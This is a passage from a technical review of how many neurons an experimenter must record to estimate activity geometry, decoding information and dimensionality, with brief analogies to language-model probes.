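The probability that any one pair fails thus falls exponentially as M grows. With more patterns there are more pairs, and the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their individual probabilities. Squaring the number of patterns roughly squares the number of pairs, but doubling M is enough to offset this because it roughly squares each pair's small probability of failure. The M required therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of patterns.

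A smooth surface has infinitely many points, but neighbouring points suffer nearly the same distortion. Lahiri and colleagues divide the surface into small cells and control the error for each cell and each pair of cells. The number of cells grows with the volume of the surface measured in correlation lengths, which is essentially the NTC. For recordings, Gao and colleagues write the sufficient number of neurons as

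M = (K/ε²) · (c₁ log NTC + c₂ log N + c₃)

- K is the number of task parameters. A single reach has one, time, and reaches in all directions have two.
- ε is the distortion that the experimenter will accept. It enters as a square, so halving it quadruples M.
- The NTC enters through its logarithm, so a much richer task needs only moderately more neurons if K stays the same.
- N is the number of neurons in the whole network. If N rises from a million to a billion, its natural logarithm goes only from about 13.8 to 20.7.
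- c₁, c₂ and c₃ are fixed constants.

The size of the network may matter even less than the formula implies. Gao and colleagues simulated random smooth surfaces in networks of 200 to 100,000 units. Distortion rose with log N at first but levelled off at around 10,000 units. They also fitted the constants, which gave

M ≈ (ln NTC + 3.5K) / ε²

Lahiri and colleagues found a similar rule in their simulations, with 1.2 times the logarithm of the volume plus 2.5K in the numerator. The number they proved sufficient was about 100 times larger than the number needed in the simulations, and an earlier proof by other researchers gave a number at least 100 times larger still. The useful numbers therefore come from simulated surfaces with no structure beyond smoothness, and a real brain region could need more neurons.

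| Task | K | NTC | Accepted distortion | Neurons by the fitted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey H's reaches | 2 | 10.5 | 0.2 | about 230 |
| The same, half the distortion | 2 | 10.5 | 0.1 | about 940 |
| The same, ten times the NTC | 2 | 105 | 0.2 | about 290 |
| Reaches in three dimensions | 3 | 25.4 | 0.2 | about 340 |

The last row is for an experiment that Gao and colleagues proposed, in which a monkey would reach to points on a sphere around its shoulder. They estimated the NTC from the smoothness they had already measured and advised recording at least 300 neurons.

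By the same rule, the actual recordings were rather small. The worst distortion across the whole surface would be about 0.29 for monkey H, with 109 neurons, and about 0.47 for monkey G, with 42. Most distances would be more accurate, since ε describes the worst pair, but fine details of the surface could easily be wrong.

### The test on the recordings

Measuring distortion requires the true distances in the full network, but nobody has recorded all of motor cortex. Gao and colleagues therefore treated each monkey's recorded neurons as the entire network, with N equal to 109 or 42, and sampled smaller groups from them. They analysed one reach direction at a time, because the monkeys reached in only eight directions but the recording was continuous in time. This left time as the only task parameter, so K was 1 and the NTC was proportional to the length of time analysed.

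For each length and each M, they drew 200 random groups of neurons and noted the distortion that 95 per cent of the groups stayed below. The theory predicts that the number of neurons needed for a given distortion rises linearly with the logarithm of the length. Straight lines fitted at distortions of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 explained between 83 and 98 per cent of the variation in the number of neurons.

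The researchers repeated the analysis with random weighted sums of all the neurons in place of single neurons. Straight lines were bound to appear, because the mathematics of random projections guarantees the accuracy. Single neurons did almost as well, with about the same number needed to reach the same distortion, as the theory requires if the activity is randomly oriented.

This is good evidence for the logarithm of the NTC, but it provides little evidence about the logarithm of N, because the full network in the test had at most 109 neurons and the samples were often a large fraction of it. The recorded neurons also came from the small area that the electrodes reached. The researchers sampled at random within this area, so the test could not show whether the area was representative of motor cortex.

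### Distributed and sparse activity

The comparison with random projections fails if the differences between activity patterns are concentrated in single neurons. Suppose an experimenter records two of four neurons, and two activity patterns are a distance of 2 apart. If the patterns differ by 1 in every neuron, the distance over any two neurons is √2, and multiplying by √(4/2) to account for the unrecorded neurons gives exactly 2. If the patterns instead differ by 2 in one neuron and not at all in the others, the same scaling gives 2.83 when that neuron is recorded, which is 41 per cent too high, and zero when it is not.

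Gao and colleagues call the first kind of activity distributed and the second sparse. To measure sparseness, they divide the largest value in each activity pattern by the pattern's length as a vector, then average over patterns. The result is 1 if only one neuron is active at a time, and 1/√M if all M neurons are equally active. The average was about a third for monkey H, compared with 0.27 for simulated activity with a random orientation and the same number of recorded neurons. The monkey's activity was therefore slightly sparser than the simulated activity.

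In further simulations with progressively sparser activity, the required number of neurons still rose linearly with the logarithm of the NTC, but the line was higher and steeper. At the level of sparseness in the monkeys, the increase was small. A region where a few specialised neurons carry most of the signal would need a much larger sample. The same applies to randomly sampling units from a trained artificial network if a few units carry most of its signal.

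Gao and colleagues expect the condition to hold in prefrontal, parietal and motor cortex and in the hippocampus, where most neurons respond to a mixture of task parameters and neighbouring neurons need not respond alike. They suggest that evolution may have favoured this arrangement because a cortical neuron receives signals from perhaps 10,000 others, a small sample of the neurons in the circuit. Those signals can convey the circuit's state only if the information is spread widely across neurons. The same spread helps experimenters, who also record from a small sample.

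The theory also requires the unrecorded neurons to resemble the recorded ones. Gao and colleagues therefore advise applying it to one well-mixed region at a time, and note that distinct cell types may need separate treatment.

### Distances between patterns

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's laboratory at Columbia University studies a similar problem for sets of separate stimuli, such as photographs. In *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?*, Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte (2024) start from the fact that the squared distance between two activity patterns is the sum of the squared differences in each neuron's activity. The average per neuron can be estimated from a random sample of neurons, just like a mean firing rate, so the estimated distances are correct on average apart from an overall scale, which most comparisons ignore.

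This holds even for sparse activity, though it may not help much. In the sparse four-neuron example, the true squared distance is 4, but half of the possible pairs of neurons give an estimate of 8 and the other half give 0. These estimates average to 4, but none of them is correct, so the number of neurons an experimenter needs still depends on how activity is spread across neurons.

In the laboratory's simulations, 50 neurons were enough for the estimated distances to correlate highly with the true ones, but the conditions were nearly ideal. The simulated network had 1,024 neurons and responded to 100 stimuli, yet the responses occupied only five dimensions, and the researchers had rotated them randomly so that every neuron carried part of the signal. In a more realistic simulation, they built the activity from distances measured with 674 neurons in monkey inferior temporal cortex, a region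 that responds to objects. A random sample of 200 simulated neurons gave quite accurate distances. An array over a patch of neurons that share a particular preference could miss distinctions that other neurons carry, and there is no simple way to correct for this.

The same work shows what happens when each measurement adds up many neurons, as in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), where one small cube of tissue contains tens of thousands of them or more. Suppose each measurement is a sum of all the neurons with random weights w. For two patterns a distance d apart, whose total activity differs by s, the expected squared difference per measurement is

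Var(w) · d² + (mean of w)² · s²

A random projection leaves only the true distance because its weights average zero, but a scan's weights are all positive, so increases in some neurons cancel decreases in others and differences in total activity dominate the result. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte prove that subtracting each pattern's average across measurements removes this bias if the weights are random and independent. Real tissue often violates this condition because neighbouring neurons tend to respond alike.

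A comparison between a brain and a model can be inaccurate even when the distances are accurate. Researchers often summarise the comparison with a score that equals 1 when the two geometries match. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, show that recording few neurons makes these scores too low. For one popular score, centred kernel alignment, sampling leaves the overlap between the geometries correct on average but inflates the score's denominator. Under the random-projection model, two identical geometries with a participation ratio of 20 would score about 0.7 if an experimenter observed one in full and the other through 20 neurons, and about 0.95 if the experimenter used 200 neurons instead.

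The bias can also change which model looks best. Kang and colleagues constructed an artificial brain and two models of it. One model matched the brain along its three strongest directions of activity, and the other matched it along the next three. The second model matched the brain better overall, but it scored lower with 30 neurons and 200 stimuli because a small sample blurs the weaker directions first.

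The correction assumes that the eigenvalues of the full population follow a power law, and uses this to estimate how much blurring has occurred. It worked on artificial data with about 20 neurons. When applied to 20 of 103 neurons recorded from V2, a visual area in monkeys, it raised every model's score. Nobody knows the true scores for V2, so this shows that the correction has the expected effect but not that the corrected scores are right.

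### Averaged activity and single trials

The reaching theory applies to activity averaged over many repeats of a simple task. Averaging removes random noise, but it also removes real changes between trials, such as lapses of attention. It lets experimenters combine recordings of different neurons from different days, which is impossible if they want to know what the brain did on a single trial.

For single trials, Gao and Ganguli studied a simpler case in which noisy responses to P stimuli lie near a flat space of K dimensions. They found that an experimenter can recover the dimensionality and decode the stimuli if M and P are both larger than K and, roughly,

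SNR · √(M·P) > K

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio of a single neuron. If K is 20 and the SNR is 0.1, the product of M and P must exceed 40,000. An experimenter could record 200 neurons for a little over 200 trials, or 100 neurons for a little over 400.

More trials help only if the geometry stays the same while the experimenter collects them. *Geometric Reliability of Neural Population Codes* (Raju, 2026) compared distances estimated from separate sets of trials in ten mice. The estimates agreed less as the time between the trials grew, even within one session. Mixing early and late trials in both sets raised the correlation between the estimates by about 0.027. The effect is small, but an average over a long session may describe a geometry the brain never had at any one moment.

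The theory also concerns distances between patterns of activity, not behaviour. Measuring these distances accurately during a reach shows how activity differs between directions and moments, but not how the muscles respond to each pattern or what the same circuit would do in a task the monkey has never performed. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (2025) raises a related question for future theory: how many neurons an experimenter must record to predict how well an animal generalises as it learns.

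## Decoding a stimulus from growing numbers of neurons in mouse visual cortex

A decoder uses the activity of some of an animal's neurons to predict a label for what the animal saw, such as which of two directions a pattern of stripes was moving in. A linear decoder bases its prediction on a weighted sum of that activity, like the simplest probes in a language model. The reaching experiments averaged activity over many repeats to reduce noise, but a decoder has to work on single trials. The benefit of adding neurons therefore depends on the noise, especially on how much of it the neurons share.

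### Linear Fisher information

The percentage of correct answers is a poor measure of this gain because it cannot exceed 100, so it flattens out even if every new neuron adds as much as the last. Researchers use linear Fisher information instead. When the best unbiased linear decoder estimates the direction of the stripes on each trial, its estimates scatter around the true direction, and the information is 1 divided by the variance of that scatter. Halving the typical error therefore quadruples the information. If two groups of neurons have independent noise, their combined information is the sum of the information in each.

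The formula is

I = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′

where f′ lists how much each neuron's average activity changes per unit change in the stimulus, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, meaning the variation between trials with the same stimulus. For a single neuron, I is the squared change in activity divided by the noise variance.

Suppose every neuron fires one extra spike for each degree the stripes turn. Each neuron has independent noise with a variance of 100, and all the neurons share noise with a variance of 1. Averaging over N neurons shrinks the independent noise but not the shared noise, so the variance of the average is 100/N + 1.

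| Neurons (N) | Information with private noise only | Information with shared noise added |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.99 |

The last column can never reach 1. If every neuron fires one extra spike, the cause could be a one-degree turn of the stripes or a fluctuation in the shared noise, and no decoder can distinguish between them.

Other kinds of shared noise have little effect on decoding. If half the neurons fire more when the stripes turn clockwise and the other half fire less, a decoder can subtract one half's activity from the other's, which cancels a fluctuation that raises all of them. Shared noise limits decoding accuracy only when it changes the activity in the same way as the stimulus does. Neuroscientists call such noise information-limiting correlations. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains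 that the cortex might have these correlations because its neurons receive their input from a smaller population and inherit its noise along with its signal.

### Three hundred neurons at a time

Information-limiting correlations are hard to measure directly because much larger correlations, which don't limit information, mask them. In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations shows signatures of information-limiting correlations*, Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021) looked for them indirectly by examining how information grows with the number of neurons.

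The researchers recorded from the primary visual cortex (V1) of four awake mice over 16 sessions, using a microscope that detects a fluorescent signal from active neurons. Each session captured between 273 and 386 neurons at once. The mice had no task and watched faint stripes drift in one of eight directions for half a second at a time, with hundreds of repeats of each direction. The researchers then measured how much information the neurons carried for distinguishing two directions 45 degrees apart. They added neurons to the analysis in random order and averaged the results over many orders.

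Each additional neuron added less information than the one before. To check whether shared noise was responsible, the researchers shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which preserves each neuron's responses to each direction but removes the correlations between neurons. The shuffled data contained more information, and the amount grew linearly with the number of neurons.

The theory behind their analysis splits the noise covariance into a part that limits information and a part that does not. If the second part on its own would allow each neuron to add the same average amount of information, c, then

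1/I_N = 1/(cN) + 1/I_∞

N is again the number of observed neurons, I_N is the information they carry, and I_∞ is the limit of I_N as N goes to infinity. The example with shared noise follows this law exactly, with c = 0.01 and I_∞ = 1.

The law predicts that a plot of 1/I_N against 1/N is a straight line that meets the vertical axis at 1/I_∞, or at zero if there is no limit. Kafashan and colleagues found almost perfectly straight lines, all of which met the axis significantly above zero. Points on such a plot share data, which makes the fit look better than it is, so they also compared models with and without a limit using the information that each new neuron added. The model with a limit fitted better in almost all comparisons, although by a small margin in the session they show in detail. For the shuffled data, the model without a limit fitted better.

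They estimate, by a long extrapolation, that reaching 95 per cent of the limit takes tens of thousands of neurons. If the true figure were 20,000, the law implies that a typical recording of 329 neurons held only about a quarter of the limiting information.

### From 90 to 95 per cent

The law can be rearranged to give the fraction of the limit that N neurons carry:

I_N / I_∞ = N / (N + N₅₀), where N₅₀ = I_∞ / c

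N₅₀ is the number of neurons needed to reach half the limit. Solving for N gives N = N₅₀ × q/(1 − q), where q is the fraction of the limit reached. Reaching 90 per cent takes 0.9/0.1, or 9, times N₅₀, and reaching 95 per cent takes 0.95/0.05, or 19, times N₅₀. Going from 90 to 95 per cent therefore takes about 2.1 times as many neurons.

Kafashan and colleagues give 48,000 neurons as a cautious estimate for 95 per cent. The estimate assumes a limit high enough to distinguish directions one degree apart, which is probably a smaller difference than mice can detect. The other rows follow from the law.

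| Share of the limit | Multiple of N₅₀ | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | about 2,500 |
| 80% | 4 | about 10,000 |
| 90% | 9 | about 23,000 |
| 95% | 19 | 48,000 |
| 99% | 99 | about 250,000 |

A decoder's discrimination threshold, the smallest difference it can reliably detect, is inversely proportional to the square root of the information. Adding the 25,000 neurons needed to go from 90 to 95 per cent of the information therefore lowers the threshold by less than 3 per cent.

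Estimates of the number of neurons in mouse V1 range from 283,000 to 655,500, so most of the information could be available from a fraction of them. The neurons needed may not be a small fraction of those that respond to the stripes, however, because the stripes covered only part of the mouse's view. On the most cautious assumption, only about as many V1 neurons respond to the stripes as are needed to obtain most of the information.

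The number of neurons needed depends only weakly on how informative the stimulus is. In two further mice, Kafashan and colleagues compared faint stripes with higher-contrast ones. Across all their data, tripling the limit on information raised the number of neurons needed to reach 95 per cent of that limit by about 36 per cent.

These numbers are for neurons chosen at random. Choosing the most informative neurons reduces the number needed, but only for one pair of directions at a time. When the researchers added the most informative neurons first, about 30 per cent of the recorded neurons carried 90 per cent of the recorded information for telling 0 from 45 degrees, but only about 55 per cent of the information for telling 45 from 90 degrees. An order chosen to work well for all the directions did no better than a random one.

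Keeping only the strongest directions of activity also loses information. The directions that accounted for 90 per cent of the noise variance contained only about 59 per cent of the information. The weaker directions carry less signal but have less noise, so a decoder can still extract a good deal of information from them. A few directions may therefore not be enough for decoding, even when the participation ratio is low.

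### Finer discrimination from larger recordings

For *High precision coding in visual cortex* (2021), Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice. From activity in the primary visual cortex (V1), a linear decoder could detect a difference of 0.35 degrees in the orientation of stripes, almost 100 times finer than the thresholds other researchers had measured in mouse behaviour. With activity from areas further along the visual pathway, the threshold was 0.37 degrees. Stringer and colleagues conclude that a mouse's perception is limited by how the rest of its brain decodes activity in the visual cortex, not by noise in that activity.

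For comparison, the threshold in one of the sessions that Kafashan and colleagues analysed was about 15 degrees. The two groups define the threshold slightly differently, but this accounts for less than a factor of two. Most of the gap probably comes from differences between the experiments. Kafashan's group used about 300 neurons and faint moving stripes, while Stringer's used tens of thousands of neurons and bold stationary stripes. In *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups*, a news item from Janelia, the research campus where Stringer's group works, Marius Pachitariu gives a similar explanation for the conflict with other studies, saying that recording more neurons and showing more stimuli makes it possible to measure finer differences.

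High precision is also compatible with a limit on information, if that limit is high. If reaching 95 per cent of the limit takes 48,000 neurons, a recording of 20,000 would contain about 89 per cent, and information would still rise slowly as neurons were added. Kafashan and colleagues add that the larger recordings captured about 3 images per second, compared with 30 in their own. The slower rate adds measurement noise, which makes information level off at a larger number of neurons.

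### Whether the information levels off at all

Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, reanalysed recordings of about 18,000 to 21,000 neurons from five of Stringer's mice and concluded that shared noise sets no upper limit on information about the stimulus. They split the noise into independent directions, divided the squared signal along each direction by the noise variance along it, and added the results to get the total information.

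The squared signal, summed over all directions of population activity, grows in proportion to the number of neurons, N. The variance in the noisiest directions also grows in proportion to N, so each of these directions contributes a roughly fixed amount of information. The variance in the quieter directions grows more slowly or even shrinks, so total information can keep growing if enough of the signal lies along those directions.

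In the recordings, a direction's share of the signal was proportional to its noise variance raised to a power, γ. A larger γ concentrates the signal in the noisiest directions. Information grows in proportion to the number of neurons, N, when γ is 1 and levels off when γ is 2. For the mouse described in most detail, information would level off if γ were above 1.86. The measured value was 1.42, which implies that information grows roughly as N^0.52, slightly faster than the square root of N. In all five mice, γ was low enough for information to keep growing without limit, even after a correction for the finite number of trials.

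Moosavi and colleagues also explain why earlier studies might have found a limit that isn't there. A good fit to the saturating law doesn't establish a limit, because a curve that keeps growing ever more slowly can look much the same over a limited range. Discarding the quieter directions of activity can also create an apparent limit. Rumyantsev and colleagues reported in 2020 that shared noise limits the information in groups of roughly 800 to 1,300 neurons in mouse visual cortex, using a method that first reduced the activity to a few directions. When Moosavi and colleagues applied this method to simulated activity whose information had no limit, the information still appeared to level off.

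This is a serious objection to the evidence for a limit, but the alternative is an extrapolation too, because it assumes that power laws measured in thousands of neurons hold in much larger populations. It also doesn't account for the eye, which supplies only a finite amount of information about any stimulus.

The two laws make very different predictions for larger recordings. Going from 20,000 to 200,000 neurons would raise the information by about 11 per cent under the saturating law with the 48,000-neuron estimate, but would more than triple it if information grows as N^0.52. Testing this would be difficult because measuring the noise correlations directly takes about as many repeats of a stimulus as there are neurons, and 200,000 repeats at one per second would last more than two days. The recordings establish that the returns from adding neurons diminish strongly, but researchers still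 dispute whether 95 per cent of a limit is a meaningful measure.

### Following a slow variable

Predicting how a value will change can take many more neurons than decoding it at one moment, according to *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a network's computation using a few latent variables, each a weighted sum of all the neurons' activity. In a network that remembers one bit, for instance, a single latent variable might settle at a positive value for 1 and a negative value for 0.

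Single neurons respond within milliseconds, but a memory may have to last for seconds. In simulations with neurons that respond in about a millisecond, a thousand neurons could support a latent variable that changed about as fast as they did, but one that changed over seconds needed about a million neurons.

Dinc and colleagues then ask what an observer can recover from only some of the neurons. Their toy model has one latent variable with two stable values and a tipping point at zero between them. Near the tipping point, a small deviation grows at a certain rate, and the observer tries to estimate this rate. When the observed neurons are a small part of the network, the error follows

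error ∝ τ / √N_obs

where τ is the time over which the latent variable changes and N_obs is the number of observed neurons. If the latent variable changes ten times more slowly, it therefore takes 100 times as many neurons to achieve the same error.

The error falls faster than the square-root rule predicts once the observer has recorded most of the network. Similarly, the error in estimating the mean of N_rec neurons from N_obs of them is proportional to √(1/N_obs − 1/N_rec), which reaches zero when every neuron is observed. In a network of a million neurons, going from 250,000 observed neurons to 500,000 cuts this error by 42 per cent, whereas the square-root rule would give 29 per cent.

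Dinc and colleagues conclude that thousands of neurons may be enough to decode a brain's state at one instant, but that predicting its activity over several seconds may take millions. The exact error rule comes from a model with a single latent variable, so the number of neurons needed for a real brain could be quite different.

### Limits without noise

Information-limiting correlations depend on noise, and a language model computes its activations with almost no noise. Processing the same text twice gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. The randomness in a chatbot's replies comes later, when software picks the next token using the model's scores. Noise therefore won't stop a decoder from distinguishing two texts that produce clearly different activations.

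A probe's accuracy can still level off as the number of units grows. The probe has to recognise a category of texts that differ in topic, length and style. Some of these differences may shift the activations in the same direction as the label does. Adding units does not average out these shifts, because all the units respond to the same text.

Information can also be missing altogether. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* points out that a brain cannot have more information than it receives. The same is true of a network without noise. Kafashan and colleagues suspect that even in the cortex, approximate computations cause most of the loss, rather than noise in the eye. A model could similarly lose information if an early layer produces nearly the same activations for two texts that a monitor needs to distinguish.

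## Whole-brain recordings and the estimate of dimensionality

A modest sample of neurons can capture the geometry of a brain's activity if that activity occupies few dimensions. But most of the evidence that brain activity is low-dimensional comes from recordings of tens or hundreds of neurons. Microscopes can now record thousands of neurons at once, and in one case a million, so researchers can check whether dimensionality levels off as they add neurons.

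Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, found that dimensionality in the taste cortex of rats grew linearly with the number of neurons, and grew faster between trials than in response to a stimulus. But *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* found that tens of neurons were enough to identify the dominant patterns of shared activity in monkey visual cortex. These early results are compatible if a small sample already shows the strongest patterns and further neurons reveal weaker ones.

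### A million neurons in mouse cortex

*Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling* (Manley, Demas and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test so far, with recordings of up to a million neurons across the cortex of mice that could run on a treadmill or groom themselves. About half the variance lay in sixteen dimensions related to the animals' behaviour. The total number of dimensions kept rising as the analysis included more neurons, with no sign of levelling off.

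They counted dimensions with shared variance component analysis (SVCA), which the documentation of their code, *scaling_analysis*, describes as a measure of reliable dimensionality. SVCA splits the neurons into two groups and the time points into two sets. Using the first set, it finds a weighted sum of each group's activity such that the two sums vary together as closely as possible, then finds a second such pair, and so on. It then tests whether each pair still varies together in the second set. Noise confined to one neuron can't produce a lasting match, because that neuron belongs to only one group.

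Thousands of dimensions passed this check. Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* reports that more than 90 per cent of them were unrelated to the mice's spontaneous movements or to sensory input. The patterns were spread across the cortex and lasted from less than a second to minutes. Alipasha Vaziri, who leads the laboratory, suggests they may reflect internal states such as hunger or motivation, but says nobody knows what they do.

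"Unbounded" describes the trend up to a million neurons, and the measured dimensionality could still stop growing beyond that. Some of the growth may also come from better detection. Noise averages out over more neurons, so a pattern too weak to detect in 10,000 neurons can become measurable in a million. The measured dimensionality then rises even though the pattern was already there. Either way, a recording of 10,000 neurons will miss the additional patterns.

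### Two thousand regions in the zebrafish brain

A larval zebrafish has a brain small enough to image whole. For *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* (2025), Wang, Mai and colleagues imaged the brains of six larvae ten times a second for about 15 minutes each. Five were hunting a single-celled animal that the researchers steered with magnets, and the sixth behaved spontaneously. Each recording contained about 2,000 active regions, most of which probably combined several neighbouring neurons.

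Wang and colleagues measured dimensionality with the participation ratio, which counts dimensions but gives more weight to those with more variance. In random subsets of the regions, the ratio rose with subset size and then levelled off.

Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, give an exact formula that explains why:

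D = N / (1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²))

Here D is the participation ratio of N neurons, v is the standard deviation of their variances, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the covariances between different neurons. The values of v, m and s are all divided by the neurons' average variance. In these units, m² + s² is the average squared covariance. When N is large, the last term dominates the denominator and D approaches 1/(m² + s²).

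The table applies the formula to neurons with equal variances, so v is zero and covariances are the same as correlations.

| Neurons (N) | D if correlations are typically 0.1 | D if typically 0.03 | D if neurons are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 92 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 527 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1,099 | 100,000 |

Even very weak correlations eventually limit dimensionality, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of neurons. With 100 neurons, the last two columns are hard to tell apart, so dimensionality can seem to grow without limit in a small recording.

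Under random sampling, a subset has on average the same mean squared covariance as the whole brain, so the participation ratio always follows a curve of this kind. The height of the ceiling differs between networks. In some theoretical models, the mean squared covariance shrinks as the network grows, and the ceiling rises in proportion to the network's size. Wang and colleagues found that covariances in the zebrafish were too large and too varied to fit these models.

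The formula also lets an experimenter extrapolate to more neurons than were recorded. Dahmen and colleagues recorded between 125 and 520 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice that saw only a grey screen. They divided each recording into periods of roughly steady activity, measured v, m and s in each, and calculated D for larger N. The calculated participation ratio levelled off by a few thousand neurons.

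To check the method, they used separate recordings of 10,000 or more neurons in mouse frontal cortex. They extrapolated the participation ratio from random samples of 275 neurons and compared it with the value measured directly in 10,000. On average, the true value was within one standard deviation of the extrapolated one. That standard deviation was typically 28 per cent of the true value, so 275 neurons gave a usable but fairly rough estimate.

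### The shape of the covariance spectrum

Two populations can have the same participation ratio and quite different activity. The earlier example, with eigenvalues of 7, 7 and 1, has two equally strong directions and a ratio of about 2.27. A population with eigenvalues of 9, 3 and 3 has the same ratio, but one direction dominates the other two. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared the whole covariance spectrum in subsets of different sizes.

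Wang and colleagues plotted each eigenvalue against its rank divided by the number of sampled regions. The curves for different random subsets nearly coincided over a wide range. For example, if the 10th largest eigenvalue in a sample of 500 regions is 8, the 20th largest in a sample of 1,000 will also be about 8. A random sample of the brain therefore has a spectrum of the same shape as the whole. They call this scale invariance, and also found it in recordings of single neurons in zebrafish and mice, made with other techniques.

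Many networks are not scale-invariant. The curves did not coincide for independent noise, for a standard model of a randomly connected network, or when the researchers kept the zebrafish eigenvalues but replaced the eigenvectors with random ones. Scale invariance therefore depends on both how strong the patterns of activity are and how they are spread over the neurons.

To explain it, Wang and colleagues place each neuron at a point in an imaginary "functional space", where neurons with similar activity are close together. The correlation between two neurons falls with the distance between them, roughly as that distance to the power −μ. If the space has d dimensions and the neurons are densely packed, the large eigenvalues follow

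λ ∝ (r/N)^(−1 + μ/d) · ρ^(μ/d)

where r is the rank of the eigenvalue and ρ is the density of sampled neurons in the space. Randomly discarding half the neurons halves ρ, which multiplies the large eigenvalues by 2^(−μ/d). If μ/d is 0.1, they fall by only 7 per cent, but if it is 0.5 they fall by 29 per cent. The spectrum is therefore nearly scale-invariant when correlations decay slowly or the functional space has many dimensions. Large differences in variance between neurons help as well. The zebrafish data fit a less dense version of the model better, and in that version the power law is only approximate.

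### Random samples and windows

The same model predicts what happens when an experimenter records a window instead of a random sample. If neighbouring neurons do unrelated things, a window is as good as a random sample. If neighbours behave alike, a window contains a narrower range of activity and has a lower participation ratio. For large samples, the prediction is

D_window ≈ D_random · (1 − R² + k²R²)^(μ/d)

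where k is the fraction of neurons in the window. R is the correlation between a neuron's position in the brain and its position in functional space, measured along the direction in which the experimenter divides the brain.

In the fish, R could be at most about 0.335 on average. At that value, if μ/d is 0.25 and the window contains a tenth of the neurons, the predicted dimensionality is 97 per cent of the value for a random sample. If R were 1, it would be 32 per cent. As the theory predicted, windows in the recordings had lower participation ratios than random samples, but much higher ones than groups of neurons that the researchers had picked for their similar activity.

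This is reassuring about windows in the zebrafish brain, at least for the participation ratio averaged over many windows, though a particular window may still be unusual. According to the theory, windows can also mislead an experimenter about how dimensionality grows with the number of neurons. When R is 1, dimensionality is proportional to k^(2μ/d), so if μ/d is 0.25, a window with ten times as many neurons has about three times the dimensionality. In a cortex where neighbouring neurons respond alike, an experimenter who keeps widening the field of view could see dimensionality rise steadily, even though it would level off in random samples of the same cortex.

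### Two ways of counting dimensions

The mouse and zebrafish results seem to contradict each other because the two groups counted different things. SVCA counts every dimension it can reliably detect, however small its variance, whereas the participation ratio gives almost no weight to low-variance dimensions.

Suppose that sixteen dimensions share half the variance equally and the other half is spread evenly over a growing number of weak ones.

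| Weak dimensions | Count of all dimensions | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 116 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 1,016 | 63.0 |
| 10,000 | 10,016 | 63.9 |

The count grows without limit, while the participation ratio cannot exceed 64. Wang and colleagues reconcile the findings in much the same way. They note that Manley's group itself observed that estimates based on principal component analysis, the method behind the participation ratio, often level off.

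*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) provides further support by applying SVCA to existing recordings from three species. In zebrafish responding to visual stimuli, the number of reliable dimensions grew roughly as the square root of the number of neurons. This number can therefore keep growing in the same species whose participation ratio levels off, so a difference between fish and mice is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

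The better measure depends on the purpose. An experimenter measuring the overall distances between activity patterns can mostly ignore the weak dimensions, because they add little to those distances. But weak dimensions matter for decoding fine details, because they can hold much of the information about a stimulus, as they did in the mouse recordings of Kafashan and colleagues.

When neural activity lies on a curved surface, dimensionality can also mean the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on that surface. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, gives the example of grid cells, neurons in the rat brain that track the animal's position. The activity of hundreds of these cells lies mostly within about six dimensions, but inside that space it forms the surface of a doughnut, which needs only two coordinates. A linear method finds the six dimensions, but only a nonlinear method can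 find the two. Perich argues that much of the dispute over whether brains are high- or low-dimensional comes from using one word for all of these quantities.

### Estimates from worm to mouse

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* used the SVCA counts to estimate the dimensionality of whole nervous systems and so judge how many neurons researchers would need to record to simulate one.

| Animal | Estimated reliable dimensions | How the estimate compares with the number of neurons |
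|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons | about 30 | about 10% |
| Larval zebrafish | hundreds | less than 0.1% |
| Mouse | about 10,000 to 1 million, by extrapolation | far lower |

The hundredfold range for the mouse comes from extrapolating power laws. Across the datasets, the number of dimensions grew as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.91. A thousandfold increase in neurons would therefore multiply the number of dimensions by about 32 at the lowest exponent and about 540 at the highest. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests that the mouse estimates differ because some recordings captured spontaneous activity and others responses to stimuli. It also warns that the length of the recordings and the variety of behaviour and stimuli limit all these counts. The mouse estimates are too far apart to say how many neurons would be enough.

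Pachitariu, Zhong and colleagues tested SVCA on simulated networks with known spectra in *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* (2026). They reported in their replies to reviewers (*Peer Review File*, 2026) that it made the eigenvalues fall off too steeply, even with many neurons and time points. They instead used a variant that does not hold back part of the recording for checking. A reviewer objected that without this check, noise could be mistaken for real dimensions, but the variant was much closer to the truth in simulations with several kinds of noise. A spectrum that falls too steeply understates the weak dimensions, so SVCA's bias is unlikely to explain why Manley and colleagues found so many dimensions.

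### Correcting for missing neurons and inputs

The participation ratio has the sampling bias described at the start. In symbols, the rule that Chun and colleagues found for it is

1/γ_naive ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ

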